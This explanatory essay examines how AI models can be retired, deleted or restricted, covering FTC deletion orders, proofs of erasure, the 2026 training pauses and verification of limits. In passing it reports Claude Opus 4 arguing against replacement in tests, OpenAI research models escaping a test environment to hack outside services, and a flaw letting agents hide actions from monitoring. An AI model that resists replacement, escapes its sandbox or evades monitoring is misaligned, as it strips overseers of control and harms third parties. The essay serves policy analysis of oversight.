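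Developers routinely retire models for commercial reasons. In an email reposted on its developer forum as *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI said a round of shutdowns in 2026 was meant to improve reliability and simplify the choice of model. On 11 December it is due to withdraw GPT-5, three GPT-5 variants, o3 and o3-pro from the API, and it recommends newer models in their place. If OpenAI had promised in the summer to retire any three leading models by the end of the year, it could meet that promise on 11 December without changing its plans, and it would still have GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November.

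Anthropic could do the same. It retired eight models between January and November 2026, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, will stay available until at least November 2027.

These retirements can even increase what a developer can do. Anthropic says that it retires models to make room for new ones, because every model it offers takes up computing capacity. The developer can use the freed capacity for something better, just as a chip owner can with the electricity saved by retiring old chips. A pledge would therefore have to exclude models already due to retire, just as negotiators in 1921 might have refused to credit Britain with battlecruisers it never meant to build.

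Anthropic has also promised not to take the fourth step. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists, so that it could bring old models back. According to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, that model's retirement in January 2026 was the first to go through the full process, which includes an interview with the model.

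Some reasons for preserving models are ordinary, such as letting researchers compare old and new ones, but others have no equivalent for tanks. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced and sometimes resorted to misconduct when it had no acceptable way to prevent it. Anthropic also thinks, more speculatively, that models might have interests. A treaty would have to either override these commitments and require deletion or accept archiving, which lasts only as long as the owner consents, as with Iran's stored centrifuges.

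### Deletion on the orders of a regulator

American regulators have already forced companies to delete models, though much smaller ones. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, to delete face-recognition models developed from customers' photos without proper consent. A 2022 order required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete models built with data that an app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the FTC ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete models derived from its shops' face-recognition images, and to tell outside firms that held the images to do the same.

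The FTC specified the models to be deleted by their origin, so the companies couldn't offer up their least useful ones instead. The requirement covered any model that a company had developed, even partly, with the improperly obtained data, as well as any derivatives that drew on that data. But the FTC didn't name individual files, so each company had to work out which of its models fitted the description.

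The companies also certified their own deletions. Everalbum had 90 days to delete the models and send the FTC a statement, under penalty of perjury, that it had done so. The FTC could demand documents and question employees, but the order did not provide for a technical test to confirm that the models were gone.

That was probably enough for companies with more to lose from a false statement than from giving up an old model. It would be much weaker for a government, or for a developer whose model is its main asset. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers a stronger version, in which at least five employees from different divisions sign to confirm that their organisation does no banned research. He expects even this to fail against a highly competent adversary.

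### What proof of deletion can show

A technical test can establish that one particular device no longer holds a model. Computer scientists call it a proof of secure erasure, and it works roughly like this:

1. The inspector establishes how much the device can store, say 10 terabytes.
2. The inspector sends it 10 terabytes of random data. Nobody can compress random data, so the device has to overwrite everything else to make room.
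3. The inspector asks for a calculation that needs all of this data, and allows too little time for the device to fetch any of it from elsewhere.
4. A correct answer shows that the device had no room left for the weights.

The proof depends on the first step, because if the device really has 11 terabytes, the last terabyte could still hold a model with a trillion weights. The proof also covers only that moment, since the owner could copy the weights back an hour later.

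The inspector also has to know that the file is the right one before it is deleted. A developer could offer a weaker or half-trained model under the name of its best, much as an owner under the point-count plan might hand over dummy missiles. The inspector could guard against this by running the model first. Scher and Thiergart suggest using secure hardware that runs only code both sides have approved, so that inspectors can check that the model being tested is the one customers use.

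None of this can rule out another copy. Anthropic sells access to Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so the weights presumably sit in several companies' data centres. Somebody could also have made a backup at any time since training. An owner that hides one tank out of a hundred keeps only that tank, but hiding a single copy of its best model is enough to stop $F$ from falling at all.

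A developer can also fine-tune a model, compress it, or train another model on its answers. These derivatives have different weights, so an inspector searching for exact copies of the original wouldn't recognise them. A treaty could ban derivatives too, as the FTC's orders did, but someone would have to establish each model's ancestry from records the developer keeps.

A developer that still has its training data and code can retrain a deleted model. If training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, retraining the model two years later would take a ninth of the original computing.

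Inspectors would do better to control the weights from the start. Scher and Thiergart propose using strong security to keep weights inside a data centre and then monitoring the data centre closely. This could work for a future model if monitoring began before training. It would come too late for models that developers have already copied to many servers, and especially for those they have published for download.

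### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training twice in 2026, and Anthropic delayed a training run once. In each case the developer decided what to stop. Large models first learn from vast amounts of data in pretraining, then usually go through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good results.

| | OpenAI, summer | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, from November |
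|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Pretraining of the next flagship model |
| What continued | Smaller training runs, other research, products | Product releases, security tests by AI agents | Smaller-scale research |
| Length | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | 11 days | At least six weeks |

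#### OpenAI's two pauses

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped its research models from running code or using tools that might reach the internet, then allowed some of this work to resume under tighter controls. On 18 August, apparently after the wider two-week pause in training had ended, OpenAI described it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company also began monitoring more of its models' activity and estimated this would add about 20% to the computing that the monitored work required.

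OpenAI's pause was narrow, and the company wrote that it "did not halt all research". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September that the company had restarted the large run four days earlier but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so the pause began on about 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the model's escape to 2 September, which may be a misprint for the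 20th. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and fixed the flaws they found.

OpenAI also released a new model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 29 September, while training was still on hold. A pause in training doesn't by itself stop a company from releasing finished models. OpenAI separately postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety criteria, but released that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

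#### Anthropic's delay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November that the company had postponed its next pretraining run from November to January. It wanted to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend) first. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers to safety and related work, is moving more than 100 others, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

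Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help build its successors, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the shorter wait to competition and to investors who want new models quickly.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He may be right about the race, but in absolute terms six weeks at the recent rate of progress is worth less than two points on the ECI. The true loss is probably smaller because the smaller experiments continued. OpenAI's two weeks come to about half a point. Neither company gave up a model that it already had.

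#### Who could confirm the pauses

Outsiders could see which products the companies released, but had to take the companies' word about training. 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, describes readers who asked what evidence would let anyone outside OpenAI check its claims. Some suspected that a safety pause might become a convenient explanation for a training run that had gone badly. There is no evidence that this happened, though outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference. A developer choosing what to pause would naturally start with the work it could most easily spare.

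OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October, so for three weeks the public couldn't have known that the pause had ended.

Two independent AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, said on 22 October that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but that the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. The review's findings concerned the system's safety, not whether training had stopped.

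Anthropic agreed in October to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices. METR might be able to confirm the delay, though the result UNN reports is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own progress. Amodei also wants a law requiring resident evaluators with the same access as employees. These evaluators could check a pause almost as it happened, by looking at what was running and asking the people who would have run the paused work.

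Neither company has stopped altogether. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued on 22 November for limiting the most powerful systems until they can be reliably controlled, and Altman proposed flexible limits on how far AI may surpass people. As of early December, these are only proposals.

### Limits that apply to the best model

#### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold prevents a developer from meeting its obligation with old models. OpenAI already uses such thresholds in its own safety rules. Its "Critical" level for cybersecurity covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 1 September, OpenAI placed Astra at that level, the first model to reach it.

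OpenAI chose the threshold, ran the tests and judged the result. It had to add safeguards before releasing a model that reached the threshold. A reduction treaty would need to specify what happens to the weights and require someone other than the developer to do the testing.

Even an independent tester could prove only that a model has a capability, not that it lacks one. Astra showed that it could attack a protected browser and operating system by building working attacks on both. A failure would have been ambiguous, because better instructions or tools might have changed the result. Scher notes that nobody can currently put a reliable upper limit on what a model can do, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Tests also become less reliable over time. Astra scored 100% on one test of its ability to exploit known flaws, but it might have seen the answers, so OpenAI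 had to build another test from 20 recent flaws.

Thresholds are good for triggering obligations, but testing can't prove that a developer has nothing above them. Testers also can't examine a model they don't know exists.

#### Which models the chips may run

A copied model file is harmless until someone runs it, so inspectors could try to control which models run. In one mechanism Scher describes, monitored AI chips would run only permitted models. A blocklist would name the forbidden models, but a developer could evade it by altering a few weights. An allowlist, which names the permitted models, is safer because it excludes any new model until someone approves it. Inspectors could leave the two best of the five models above off the allowlist without having to find every copy.

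The chips would have to prove which model they were running, which is difficult with current hardware and software, much of it proprietary. Scher points out that similar technology to stop people copying films and music has a poor record.

The other gap is chips that nobody monitors. The trillion-weight model would fit in the memory of 13 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each, so a cluster just under the 16-chip limit of the proposed AI treaty could run it. One small cluster does far less work than a data centre running thousands of copies, so the rule would be much better at limiting the total use of a forbidden model than at ensuring that no copy exists.

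An allowlist would also need to be revised very often. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Sol, and each update is a new set of weights. If approvals took as long as treaty decisions usually do, developers would push for exemptions for minor updates. They could then split a large improvement into several "minor" updates.

#### Verified limits on training

A pledge about existing models leaves developers free to train new ones, so a treaty could also restrict future training. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips do and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Inspectors would check the records, partly by rerunning some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust.

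The records would have to be nearly complete. A data centre with 100,000 H100s provides 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. At 40% of the chips' rated speed, a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the most that the proposed treaty would allow, takes about 700,000 chip-hours. Even if the operator could account for 99% of its chips' time, the remaining 1% would be enough for a run of that size. The records would need to be even more accurate if the operator could spread a run over several sites.

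Verification through a trusted data centre would have settled most of the doubts about the 2026 pauses. OpenAI could have shown how many chip-hours its largest run needed and what the chips did during the pause. But such a data centre would be hard to build, because the company's records and work might reveal trade secrets.

Limits on large runs would still leave developers free to improve their methods. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, too few for inspectors to find reliably. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer working in secret would eventually want more computing power. Scher suggests that inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored clusters and reject any that use new methods. This would stop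 developers from using secretly developed methods on monitored clusters, but not on hidden chips.

He expects whistleblowers and intelligence services to be the most effective way to find secret projects. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and governments could offer rewards and asylum to those who report violations. These methods will become less useful as AI takes over the research. A project that now needs a team of experts might then need only chips and a copy of a capable model, so hardly anyone could report it.
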